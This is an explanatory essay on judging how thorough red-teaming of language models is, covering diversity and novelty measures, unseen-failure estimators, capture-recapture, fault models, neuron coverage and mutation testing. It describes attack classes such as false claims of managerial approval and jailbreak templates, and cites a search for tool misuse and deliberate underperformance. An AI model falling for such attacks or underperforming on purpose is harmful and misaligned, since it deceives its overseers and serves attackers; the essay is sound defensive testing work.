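A customer might falsely claim that the manager approved a refund for a sofa, a wedding dress or a birthday cake. Varying the product makes the attacks more diverse on either measure, though the chatbot fails in the same way each time. The paper warns that attacks can have diverse embeddings without being diverse in style or risk category. Measured diversity can even fall when a team finds a new failure mode, if the new attack differs from an old one by only a few words.

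Clustering groups attacks with similar embeddings, and each group is counted as one kind of attack. Some clustering methods need the number of groups in advance, so a method set to 20 returns 20 groups whether there are three failure modes or 300. Others join any attacks whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces more groups from the same attacks. Clustering the agent's actions instead avoids counting a reworded attack as a new kind, but it can group different weaknesses together when they lead to the same action.

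A novelty score measures how much a finding differs from a library of known attacks, often as the distance to the closest match. Translating an old attack into a language missing from the library can raise its score, and so can using an out-of-date library. The score helps decide which findings a person should examine first, but a high score doesn't establish that the failure mode is new.

### What happens when the measures disagree

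Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine several of these measures in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their program searched OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for six categories of failure, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. A category counts as covered if at least one attack in it scores above a threshold. The program must also keep the diversity of its attacks above a minimum. They measure novelty as distance from the starting prompts and public benchmarks, and experts separately rate each finding's novelty from 1 to 10.

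The researchers then removed these requirements one at a time.

| Version of the search | Vulnerabilities | Categories covered | Novel findings | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| No minimum diversity | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 | 0.42 |
| No minimum coverage | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 | 0.78 |
| No limit on attacks | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 | 0.83 |

Without a minimum for coverage, the attacks were nearly as diverse and produced nearly as many novel findings, but they reached only two categories. A team that reported only diversity and novelty would not have noticed the missing categories. Category coverage is also a limited measure because it soon reaches its maximum. In the same study, template attacks covered all six categories with 18 vulnerabilities and an existing program, AdvPrompter, did so with 23, so both had the same coverage as the search that found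 47.

The unlimited search also shows how quickly returns can fall. The study's efficiency figures match the number of vulnerabilities found per 100 attacks, which implies that this search used about 4,700 attacks instead of 1,000. The extra 3,700 attacks found only five more vulnerabilities, one of them novel. Statisticians can use this kind of slowdown to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

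### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes another version, in which the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample of the words he knew. Their models were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 more words that he never used there. In both cases, most of the information about the unseen species or words comes from those that appear only once or twice.

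*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal and the behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the code, as the animal's species. Red teamers can similarly treat each confirmed failure as an animal and its failure mode as the species.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next finding belongs to a new mode:

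chance of a new mode = modes seen once / number of findings.

If 12 of the chatbot's 30 known failure modes have appeared only once among the 200 findings, the estimated chance that the next finding will show a new mode is 12/200, or 6%. This is because, if the findings were shuffled, the last one would show a new mode only if no other finding shared its mode, which is true of 12 of the 200.

The 6% applies to successful attacks. If 4% of attempts succeed, the 200 findings took 5,000 attempts, so the chance that the next attempt reveals a new mode is 12/5,000, or 0.24%. At that rate the team should expect to make about 417 more attempts before it finds one.

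The 6% also isn't the share of modes that the team has missed, because many rare modes can together account for few findings. To estimate the number of modes, the Chao1 formula also uses those that have appeared exactly twice:

estimated total = modes found + (modes seen once)² / (2 × modes seen twice).

With six modes seen twice, the Chao1 estimate is 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42 modes. On this estimate, the team has found 71% of them. However, Chao1 is normally a lower bound, because many very rare modes may be almost entirely missing from the sample.

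*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of how low the Chao1 estimate can be. The paper sorts 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question into six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. It then assumes 21 more possible meanings, each with a 1% chance of appearing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new meaning is 20%, very close to the assumed total of 21%. But Chao1 estimates only 2.25 unseen meanings instead of 21.

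Böhme also gives a formula for how many new modes to expect from further testing. If u is the estimated number of unseen modes, f the number seen once, n the number of findings so far and m the number of further findings, the expected number of new modes is

u × [1 − (1 − f / (n × u + f))^m].

For the chatbot, u is 12, and another 200 findings should reveal between seven and eight new modes. At $50 per finding, the first 30 modes cost an average of $333 each, and each new one would cost about $1,300. Ecologists generally avoid making such forecasts beyond twice the original sample size.

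Böhme tested these methods on six open-source programs and gave a separate example using libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. In that example, a fuzzer called AFL had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs. Of these, 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. An estimated one input in 142,000 would reveal a new path, and AFL had found an estimated 77.6% of the paths it could reach. Twelve hours later, estimated coverage was about 98%.

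These percentages imply estimated totals of about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. Stopping after a day would still have been reasonable, since the next six days added only about 300 paths.

### Comparing what two teams found

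Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. Suppose one team finds 40 failure modes in the chatbot, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 modes, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the modes, the total is 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 58 different modes, so an estimated 42 remain. The estimate is a useful check because the teams don't need to agree on a taxonomy in advance, although someone must decide which of their findings match.

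The estimate assumes that one team finding a failure mode doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Shared tips break this assumption. If both teams read the same list of jailbreaks and find 20 modes in common instead of 12, the estimate falls to 60. Together, the teams would appear to have found 50 of 60 modes when there were really 100.

Teams that never communicate can have the same problem, because some modes are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 modes, of which 40 are easy and 160 are hard. Each team finds half the easy ones. The first also finds 20 hard ones and the second finds 10, so their totals are again 40 and 30. On average they would share about 11 modes, giving an estimate of about 107, little more than half the true number.

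Different specialities have the opposite effect. If one team tries only encodings and the other only social pressure, they may find just four failure modes in common, and the estimate rises to 300. Overlap can be small in practice. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites an estimate that each year other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). The formula gives the same result whether the searchers look in different places or the software has an enormous number of flaws.

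### How red teaming breaks the assumptions

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that findings are independent draws and that the chance of drawing each mode stays the same, but red teamers change what they try whenever something works. Suppose that after the first 200 findings, someone discovers a template for one of the chatbot's common failure modes, and contestants use it for 800 more successes. Still only 12 modes have been seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 6% to 1.2%. The lower estimate may be correct while everyone copies the template, but nobody has learned anything more about the other modes.

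Chao1 would stay at 42, because it ignores how often common modes appear. Search programs can distort either estimate. If a program keeps producing the same few patterns, it will see few modes exactly once, which makes fewer modes appear to remain. A program that avoids its earlier findings has the opposite effect, because it keeps rare modes at a count of one. Böhme says the methods do not apply to software testing tools that systematically choose a new path with every input. An even grid with one test per cell has the same problem.

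Adaptation can also produce a false plateau. A few hours into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths, then suddenly found many more. A new template could cause a similar jump in a contest. Böhme found that such distortions faded as AFL made fewer discoveries, but *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work by Böhme and colleagues showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers like AFL. People are even harder to model because a contestant can invent a new strategy at any time.

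Sorting failures into modes also adds error, because two reviewers could reasonably group the chatbot's 200 findings differently and reach very different estimates. Biologists have similar trouble sorting animals into species. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

| How reviewers sort the rare findings | Modes | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Chao1 total |
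|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sorting | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 42 |
| Combine the 12 modes seen once into six pairs | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 24 |
| Split each mode seen twice into two modes | 36 | 24 | 0 | 12% | 312 |

Each change affects only 12 findings, but the estimated total ranges from 24 to 312. (When no mode has appeared exactly twice, Chao1 adds f(f − 1)/2 to the number of modes found, where f is the number of modes seen once.) In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) saw a similar effect in sensor recordings of people's movements. When they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 finer situations, the estimated share of under-sampled situations rose, though the recordings were the same.

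Even with perfect sorting, 200 findings leave a lot of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent samples. With probability 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the truth. For 200 findings and 95% confidence, this is 36 percentage points, so the true chance of a new mode could be anywhere from 0 to 42%. That is a worst-case guarantee, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 1% to 11%. Neither calculation includes errors from adaptation or sorting.

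Language models also don't meet Böhme's requirement that the same input always trigger the same behaviour, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Treating each reply, rather than each prompt, as a draw avoids this problem as long as the model and its settings stay the same.

The more serious limitation for security is that attackers don't search as testers do. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme says the estimate of remaining risk applies only to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the testers'. An attacker might know a technique the testers have never considered. Even if a failure mode would account for only one in a thousand of the testers' findings, an attacker who learns about it can use it every time.

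### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) proposes using the Good–Turing estimate to decide when software is ready for release. If beta testers encounter defects 200 times, and 12 of the defects appear only once, the bound is again 6%. It is an upper bound because it counts every defect seen once as evidence of undiscovered defects, though some are common defects that happened to appear only once.

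The result depends on several conditions:

- The data must record encounters by ordinary users, not by people hunting for failures.
- Repeated encounters with the same defect must stay in the data.
- Everyone must use the same version of the software.
- The encounters must be interchangeable draws from the people who will use the released product.

A list with one entry per defect is useless for this purpose, because every defect appears exactly once and the bound would be 100% however well people had tested the software. Bug bounties that pay only for the first report tend to produce such lists.

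The bound also holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested it on simulated software with 20 equally common defects. With 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer relying on one small beta test would therefore have almost an even chance of underestimating the risk. The researchers suggest adding a margin for sampling error. They haven't tested the bound on real software because public bug archives don't record how many users encountered each defect.

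In the 6% example, the sample contains only encounters with defects. If the 200 encounters came from 10,000 visits to the shop's chatbot, with at most one per visit, the corresponding estimate per visit is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. A developer therefore also needs to record visits without failures.

The authors argue that the bound also covers defects hidden behind other undiscovered defects, since users can't reach the hidden one without first meeting the other. But repairing a known defect can expose users to others hidden behind it. Suppose the chatbot crashes whenever a customer mentions a gift card. Once the shop fixes the crash, many customers might find that the chatbot also misstates the card's balance. The estimate from the old version doesn't include this risk, so the shop has to start counting again after a repair. The bound also doesn't account for severity, so a rude reply counts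 the same as a leaked address.

### Which findings to use and what to record

Automated sampling fits the assumptions best, as long as the program generates attacks the same way throughout and the target doesn't change. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues sampled before training their attacker are a good example. Estimates from such a sample would cover only failures which that program could find, but their meaning would be clear. An adaptive search can include a similar sample by reserving part of its budget for attacks from a fixed generator.

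A competition is more likely to reveal failures that a program can't find, but it needs a different unit of counting. Böhme describes a version of Chao1 for samples that can each contain several species. In a contest, each person can be one sample, so a contestant who uses a template 63 times counts once for that failure mode. If 14 modes each have one discoverer and seven have exactly two, the estimated total is 30 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 44, close to the earlier estimate of 42. Counting by person removes the effect of individuals repeating themselves, but not the effect of contestants sharing tips.

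*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related check. Fuzzing researchers often combine all the inputs from a fixed period, such as 15 minutes, into one sample. Changing the period to an hour should leave the estimated total roughly the same. If it doesn't, the estimate is probably unreliable. Contest organisers could group findings by person, by team and by day, then compare the resulting estimates.

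These methods suit taxonomy-guided tests poorly because the test writers choose how often each kind of attack appears. Two teams working from separate taxonomies can still use capture–recapture, though knowledge they share can bias the estimate.

To make any of these estimates possible, a competition or search should keep:

- every attempt in order, including failures and duplicates
- the exact version and settings of the target, and any changes to the attacking program
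- who made each attempt, how long they worked, and which earlier attack or shared tip they used
- the failure modes assigned by at least two reviewers working separately, with their disagreements

This information is hard to reconstruct later. To estimate the hours people spent on Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, Sharma and colleagues had to divide the activity logs into blocks of time and choose the block length that best matched the hours reported in a survey. Tava recommends tracking the mix of attacks alongside the success rate, which requires knowing the order of attempts as well as the final totals.

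With these records, a team can test an estimate before relying on it. The chatbot's testers could write down their forecast of seven or eight new modes, collect another 200 findings in the same way, and have the same reviewers sort them. If 20 new modes appear, the estimate of 42 was too low, and the team shouldn't use it to decide when to stop.

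## Fault models and coverage criteria from software testing

Software engineers often decide in advance what their tests must achieve before they stop testing, a rule they call a test adequacy criterion. One common criterion requires the tests to run every line of the program at least once. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that developers use such criteria as a substitute for the number of faults still unfound, which nobody can know.

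*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) examined when passing tests would prove a program correct. The proof needs a test selection criterion that is both *reliable* and *valid*. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail, and valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those sets reveals it. One passing test set that satisfies such a criterion proves the program correct, because any error would have made every such set fail. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the theorem is useful only when someone can show that the tests are reliable.

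### Off-by-one faults

Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an ordinary program that grants a refund if the purchase was at most 30 days ago. The program passes tests at day 10 and day 50. It would also pass them if the programmer had mistakenly written "fewer than 30", and a thousand more tests between day 0 and day 20 wouldn't reveal the mistake. We can't conclude much from passing tests until someone states which faults the tests would have caught.

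Off-by-one errors are a classic fault model. A tester who uses it assumes that the programmer understood the rule but put the boundary one step too high or too low, and so tests values on either side of the boundary.

| Rule in the program | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 31 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 days (correct) | Refund | Refund | No refund | No refund |
| Fewer than 30 days | Refund | No refund (wrong) | No refund | No refund |
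| At most 31 days | Refund | Refund | Refund (wrong) | No refund |

The limit of 31 days gives the right answer on day 30 and the wrong one on day 31, so each fault needs its own test. If the program compares the number of days with a single whole-number limit, the two boundary tests together also prove that it is correct for every possible day. A refund on day 30 means the limit is at least 30, and a refusal on day 31 means it is below 31, so the limit must be 30. This proof is a small instance of Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem, and it depends entirely on the assumption about the program's form. The tests would not reveal that a program counts from the delivery date instead of the purchase date, because that fault is outside the model.

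A chatbot doesn't have to follow any such form. It might refuse a refund on day 31 but grant one on day 45 because the customer mentions a funeral, and it might answer differently when asked again. Boundary tests are still worth running on it, but they show much less about how it will respond in other cases.

### A fault model for a language model

A fault model for a language model has to start from how failures occur rather than from typical programming mistakes, because nobody writes the rules that go wrong. A workable version would have four parts, filled in here for false claims of permission, the largest family of mechanisms that AHA found in coding agents.

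| Part | Question it answers | False claims of permission at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets off the failure? | A message saying that someone in authority has approved an exception |
| Enabling condition | What allows the trigger to work? | The chatbot can act on an approval without checking it against a record |
| Affected behaviour | What goes wrong? | The chatbot takes actions that need permission, such as granting late refunds or disclosing addresses |
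| Severity | How bad is the result? | A late refund costs the shop money; a disclosed address could put someone in danger |

To test the trigger, testers would vary who supposedly gave permission and whether the claim arrives in a chat, an email or an attachment. To test the enabling condition, they would repeat the attacks after requiring the chatbot to check a list of approvals, which should stop most of the failures. They should also include genuine approvals, since a chatbot that rejects every approval has a different fault. Severity helps to decide how many attempts to make. For late refunds, 29 attempts might be enough, since they would usually produce at least one failure if the failure rate were 10%. For addresses, the shop might want 299 attempts, which would usually produce at least one failure at a rate of 1%.

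Goodenough and Gerhart's reliability condition is hard to meet here. One false claim of permission may not represent all the others, because small changes of wording can matter, as Moshood and colleagues found with their edited requests. Testers therefore need to sample many messages from each class, and the result applies only to messages like those they sampled.

### Coverage of code

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests execute, so testers can use it without predicting particular faults. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* notes that testers use it mainly to see which tests are missing, and less to decide whether they have finished testing.

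Suppose the refund program also requires a receipt. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements the tests run, and decision coverage is the share of its branches they take. Modified condition coverage is stricter and requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions, so four here. Testing day 10 and day 50, each with and without a receipt, gives 100% on all three measures but would miss the fault in a program written with "fewer than 30".

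Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how well coverage predicts fault detection. They made 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests for five Java programs, which ranged from about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected.

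Suites with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation weakened. On their scale, 1 means that coverage and fault detection rank the suites in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as modified condition coverage, predicted fault detection little better than simple ones, although a US aviation standard requires a close relative of modified condition coverage for the most critical aircraft software.

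Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal neglected code, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good. Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, later criticised holding test suite size fixed. Developers add tests to cover more of the program, and the suite grows as a result, so holding its size fixed can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

Chen and colleagues built test sets one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage. On 231 real faults, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. However, once the tests had covered everything they could, coverage could no longer help choose new ones, and some faults were still undetected. Coverage therefore seems useful for choosing the next test but a poor reason to stop testing, and the same is probably true of coverage of a red team's grid.

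### Coverage of neurons

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of code run whatever the input. The behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that make up the network. They proposed measuring

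neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons.

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, and this choice can greatly change the measured coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input produces 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

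DeepXplore altered inputs to activate more neurons and, at the same time, make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement meant that at least one network was probably wrong, so nobody had to label the correct answers. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left in one image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version. These errors don't show that neuron coverage was responsible, because the program also searched directly for disagreements. Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors. They included coverage partly because a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same underlying fault.

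Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage is useful. They modified two standard attacks on image and driving networks to also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

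Some of the decline in successful attacks may come from the added goal, since requiring an attack to also activate more neurons restricts how it can cause errors. The results are therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about its value for judging tests made in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against using coverage as an objective but do not call it useless.

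Validating a coverage measure with successful attacks is also problematic. Aghababaeyan et al. (2023) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* that a measure can respond to artificial attacks without tracking how many faults a set of natural inputs would reveal.

### Neuron coverage and jailbreaks

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to four language models released between 2022 and 2024. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 more of various kinds. The table shows average increases in the models' attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it.

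| Queries added | Increase in neuron coverage | Increase in top-neuron patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 500 paraphrases of existing queries | 3.2% | 33.0% |
| 500 jailbreak attempts | 15.2% | 33.0% |

These are relative increases. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the jailbreak attempts raised neuron coverage from 51% to about 61%. The other measure in the table counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons. Nearly every query produced its own pattern, so a third more queries yielded about a third more patterns, whether or not the added queries contained anything new.

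Zhou and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise jailbreak attempts from the number of activated neurons in each part of the model. It distinguished these attempts from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61% across three of the models. Its performance varied, and with Pythia-12B it wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless questions in one dataset.

Even if the classifier were perfectly accurate, it would not show whether a set of tests is adequate, because it judges one query at a time and adequacy depends on what the whole set leaves untested. If one set of 500 jailbreak attempts used a single template and another set of 500 used 50 unrelated ideas, a perfect classifier would flag every attempt in both, so its results would not show which set covered more failure modes.

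The classifier may also be detecting unusual text instead of a failed safeguard. Two of the models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. Yet the jailbreak attempts increased Pythia's neuron coverage by 24%, more than Llama's 19%, and the classifier was most accurate on OPT-125M. A useful control would have been harmless prompts with the same odd features, such as long role plays that end in an innocent request.

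In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison closer to this control on older language models, from BERT to LLaMA 7B. They altered inputs and compared the altered inputs that caused errors with those that didn't. Those that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage, which suggests that most of the gain came from the inputs being new. But neuron coverage usually rose with the variety of the tests, so it may be a reasonable measure of variety.

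Zhou and colleagues' standard for a good coverage measure is questionable for safety testing. They wanted paraphrases to add little coverage because paraphrases should be redundant. That makes sense for simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, but rewording a harmful request can turn a refusal into compliance. A measure that treats every paraphrase as redundant could discourage testers from looking for such failures.

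The best evidence for neuron coverage comes from a small experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote jailbreak prompts, and the researchers chose which versions to develop further. By the fifth round, choosing the versions that added the most coverage had produced 32 successful prompts, compared with 12 from choosing at random. The researchers didn't test choosing by the judge's score, which is how most search programs choose. They also counted successes without grouping them into failure modes.

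Some newer measures have more basic defects. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, and running the same tests in a different order shouldn't change it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a leading measure, NLC, violates both principles. Attack success rate would violate the first if used as an adequacy criterion, because adding an unsuccessful attack lowers the rate.

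Storage needs and limited access also restrict the use of neuron coverage. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries, and outside testers can't see the neurons of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.2.

### Covering every pair

Combination testing needs no access to a model's internals. It relies on the observation that many failures in ordinary software depend on only one or two factors, and few depend on more than a handful. For example, a program might crash only when someone prints in colour on a particular printer, whatever the paper size or language. Testers can find such failures by testing every pair of settings at least once, without trying every full combination.

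A red team could apply this to the shop's four rules, three kinds of pressure and three languages. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, but the 12 tests below cover every pair of values. Each cell gives the language to use.

| Rule | Plain request | Claimed authority | Invented emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late refunds | English | Spanish | Polish |
| Protect addresses | Spanish | Polish | English |
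| No unapproved discounts | Polish | English | Spanish |
| No invented warranties | English | Spanish | Polish |

Every rule appears with every kind of pressure, and every row and column contains all three languages. No smaller set could cover every pair, because the rules and kinds of pressure alone form 12 pairs and each test covers only one of them. Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests more in larger grids. In the earlier example of 12 risk categories, 17 mechanisms and ten languages, 204 tests can cover every pair, while covering every full combination would take 2,040.

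These tests can miss a failure that requires three particular values. If the chatbot discloses addresses only when someone claims authority in English, the tests won't reveal it, because they combine that rule and pressure only in Polish. Covering every triple would solve this, but with three factors that means running all 36 combinations. With more factors, covering every triple takes fewer tests than running every combination. For example, four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but 27 tests can cover every triple and nine can cover every pair.

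It is unclear whether language model failures usually involve so few factors, because the strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* and in Shida and colleagues' test combined several techniques.

Randomness also removes much of the smaller set's advantage. One run of each test is often enough for ordinary software, but a chatbot may fail a test only one time in ten. If the red team can make 360 attempts, it could run the 12 tests 30 times each or all 36 combinations ten times each. Either way, each pairing of a rule with a kind of pressure gets 30 attempts. Suppose a failure needs one particular combination of all three factors and then occurs 10% of the time. The full grid has a 65% chance of finding it. The smaller set has a 96% chance if it includes that combination and no chance if it doesn't, which averages 32% over the 36 possibilities.

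Covering pairs is therefore most useful when each different test takes a lot of work to prepare, such as when an agent needs its own files, accounts and web pages. If a program can write all 36 prompts with almost no effort, using the full grid with fewer repetitions makes more sense.

### Which criteria carry over

Structural coverage still works for the ordinary code around a language model, such as permission checks, filters and the tools an agent uses. The software error that Anthropic's bounty exposed was in this kind of code. Red teams should test it with conventional methods, including boundary tests, before spending money on attacks against the model.

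For the model itself, neuron coverage might help developers choose among candidate tests, but there is little reason to use it to decide when to stop testing. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend combining measures that depend on a network's structure with others that don't. Coverage of written requirements and combinations of factors doesn't depend on that structure. It carries over well from software testing because it needs only a list of what the model should do and the conditions to vary.

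Criteria based on a fault model carry over best, provided that they state a failure rate instead of treating one test as conclusive. The shop could require 299 independently sampled attempts, none of them successful, for each of its four rules under each of the three kinds of pressure. Those 3,588 attempts would give 95% confidence, for each combination, that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. Passing would not show that the stated faults are the right ones, or that the attempts resemble what a determined attacker would write. The shop could check part of this by planting known faults and measuring the share that its tests detect, called the mutation score. It would still need crowds and open-ended searches to find faults that should be added to the list.

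## Mutation testing and models with planted faults

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. Testers make many copies of a program, plant one small fault in each, and count how many of the faults the tests reveal. They call the altered copies mutants. Suppose the shop's refund program has three lines:

1. Count the days since the purchase.
2. If there are more than 30, refuse the refund.
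3. Otherwise, grant it.

The shop has two tests, one that checks for a refund on day 10 and one that checks for a refusal on day 50. A mutation tool makes five mutants, each with one change.

| Change | Day 10 | Day 50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2: "fewer than 30" | Refuses (wrong) | Grants (wrong) | Detected |
| Line 3: refuse it | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses | Detected |
| Line 2: "30 or more" | Grants | Refuses | Missed |
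| Line 2: "more than 31" | Grants | Refuses | Missed |
| Line 2: "31 or more" | Grants | Refuses | Equivalent |

The last mutant isn't faulty, because a whole number above 30 is always 31 or more. No test could detect it, so testers call it equivalent and leave it out of the score:

mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 2 / (5 − 1) = 50%.

Each missed mutant points to a missing test. Adding tests for day 30 and day 31 catches the other two and raises the score to 100%. If the shop had counted the equivalent mutant as a fault, the score could not have risen above 80%, and someone might have spent hours looking for a test that can't exist. No general procedure exists for recognising equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5–20% of all mutants.

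Mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests fixed, whereas Moshood and colleagues edited the prompts and left the models alone.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

A mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. The usual argument that they do relies on two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent, so their programs are nearly right and their mistakes resemble small edits. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones.

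Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, compared mutants to 45 known security flaws in Java programs. They used a language model to make small changes to the repaired code and recorded which tests each mutant failed. For 25 of the flaws (56%), at least one mutant failed exactly the same tests as the flaw. In one case, changing a single comparison disabled the repair and brought back an infinite loop.

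However, only 3.9% of the mutants matched a flaw this closely, so an ordinary mutation score would mostly reflect the other 96%. Many of the flaws also caused only one test to fail, which makes an exact match easier.

Studies of mistakes made by human programmers have generally favoured mutation testing. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Chekam and colleagues in which stronger mutation testing was associated with better fault detection. Chekam and colleagues also criticised the common practice of planting faults in an otherwise correct program, because real programs already contain faults when testing begins.

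### Faults in AI-written programs

Hamidi and colleagues then asked whether the method still works when language models write both the programs and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs, of which 73,785 behaved differently from a correct solution. The researchers discarded the easy faults and kept at most one per task from each model, leaving 6,066 faults.

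They chose tests at random from a larger pool, keeping only those that raised a given measure, until the chosen set scored as well as the whole pool. They then distinguished between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from the correct one. It detects the fault only if its expected answer also shows that the output is wrong. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

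| Measure used to choose tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |

Branch coverage is ahead in both columns, so these averages don't support Hamidi and colleagues' conclusion that mutation testing marginally outperforms coverage. The averages give a combination with 14 faults the same weight as one with 912. When every fault counts equally, mutation testing is slightly ahead on detection, at about 1.6% against 1.1% for branch coverage, but it still triggers fewer faults. It also takes much more compute to run.

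The difference between triggering and detecting a fault is far larger than any difference between the measures. For example, suppose the shop's program wrongly refuses refunds on day 30, and a language model writes a test after reading the program. The test will probably require a refusal on day 30, so the faulty program will pass. A mutant that grants the refund would fail the test and count as detected, even though that mutant is the correct program. A set of such tests could have a mutation score of 100% and never reveal the fault.

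Hamidi and colleagues tried to fix this by hiding the program and having the language model work out the expected answers from the task description. The detection rate of the mutation-based tests rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. The rate for the coverage-based tests did not change. The researchers attribute this to having changed only the expected answers and not the inputs, but that was also true of the mutation-based tests, so the improvement needs checking. The underlying problem is still clear. Expected answers serve the same purpose as the judge in red teaming, and choosing better attacks can't make up for a judge that marks failures as correct.

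The results also cast doubt on the competent-programmer assumption. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that language models make different kinds of mistakes than people do, often because they misread a vague description. A program that solves the wrong problem may differ too much from the correct one for small edits to imitate it.

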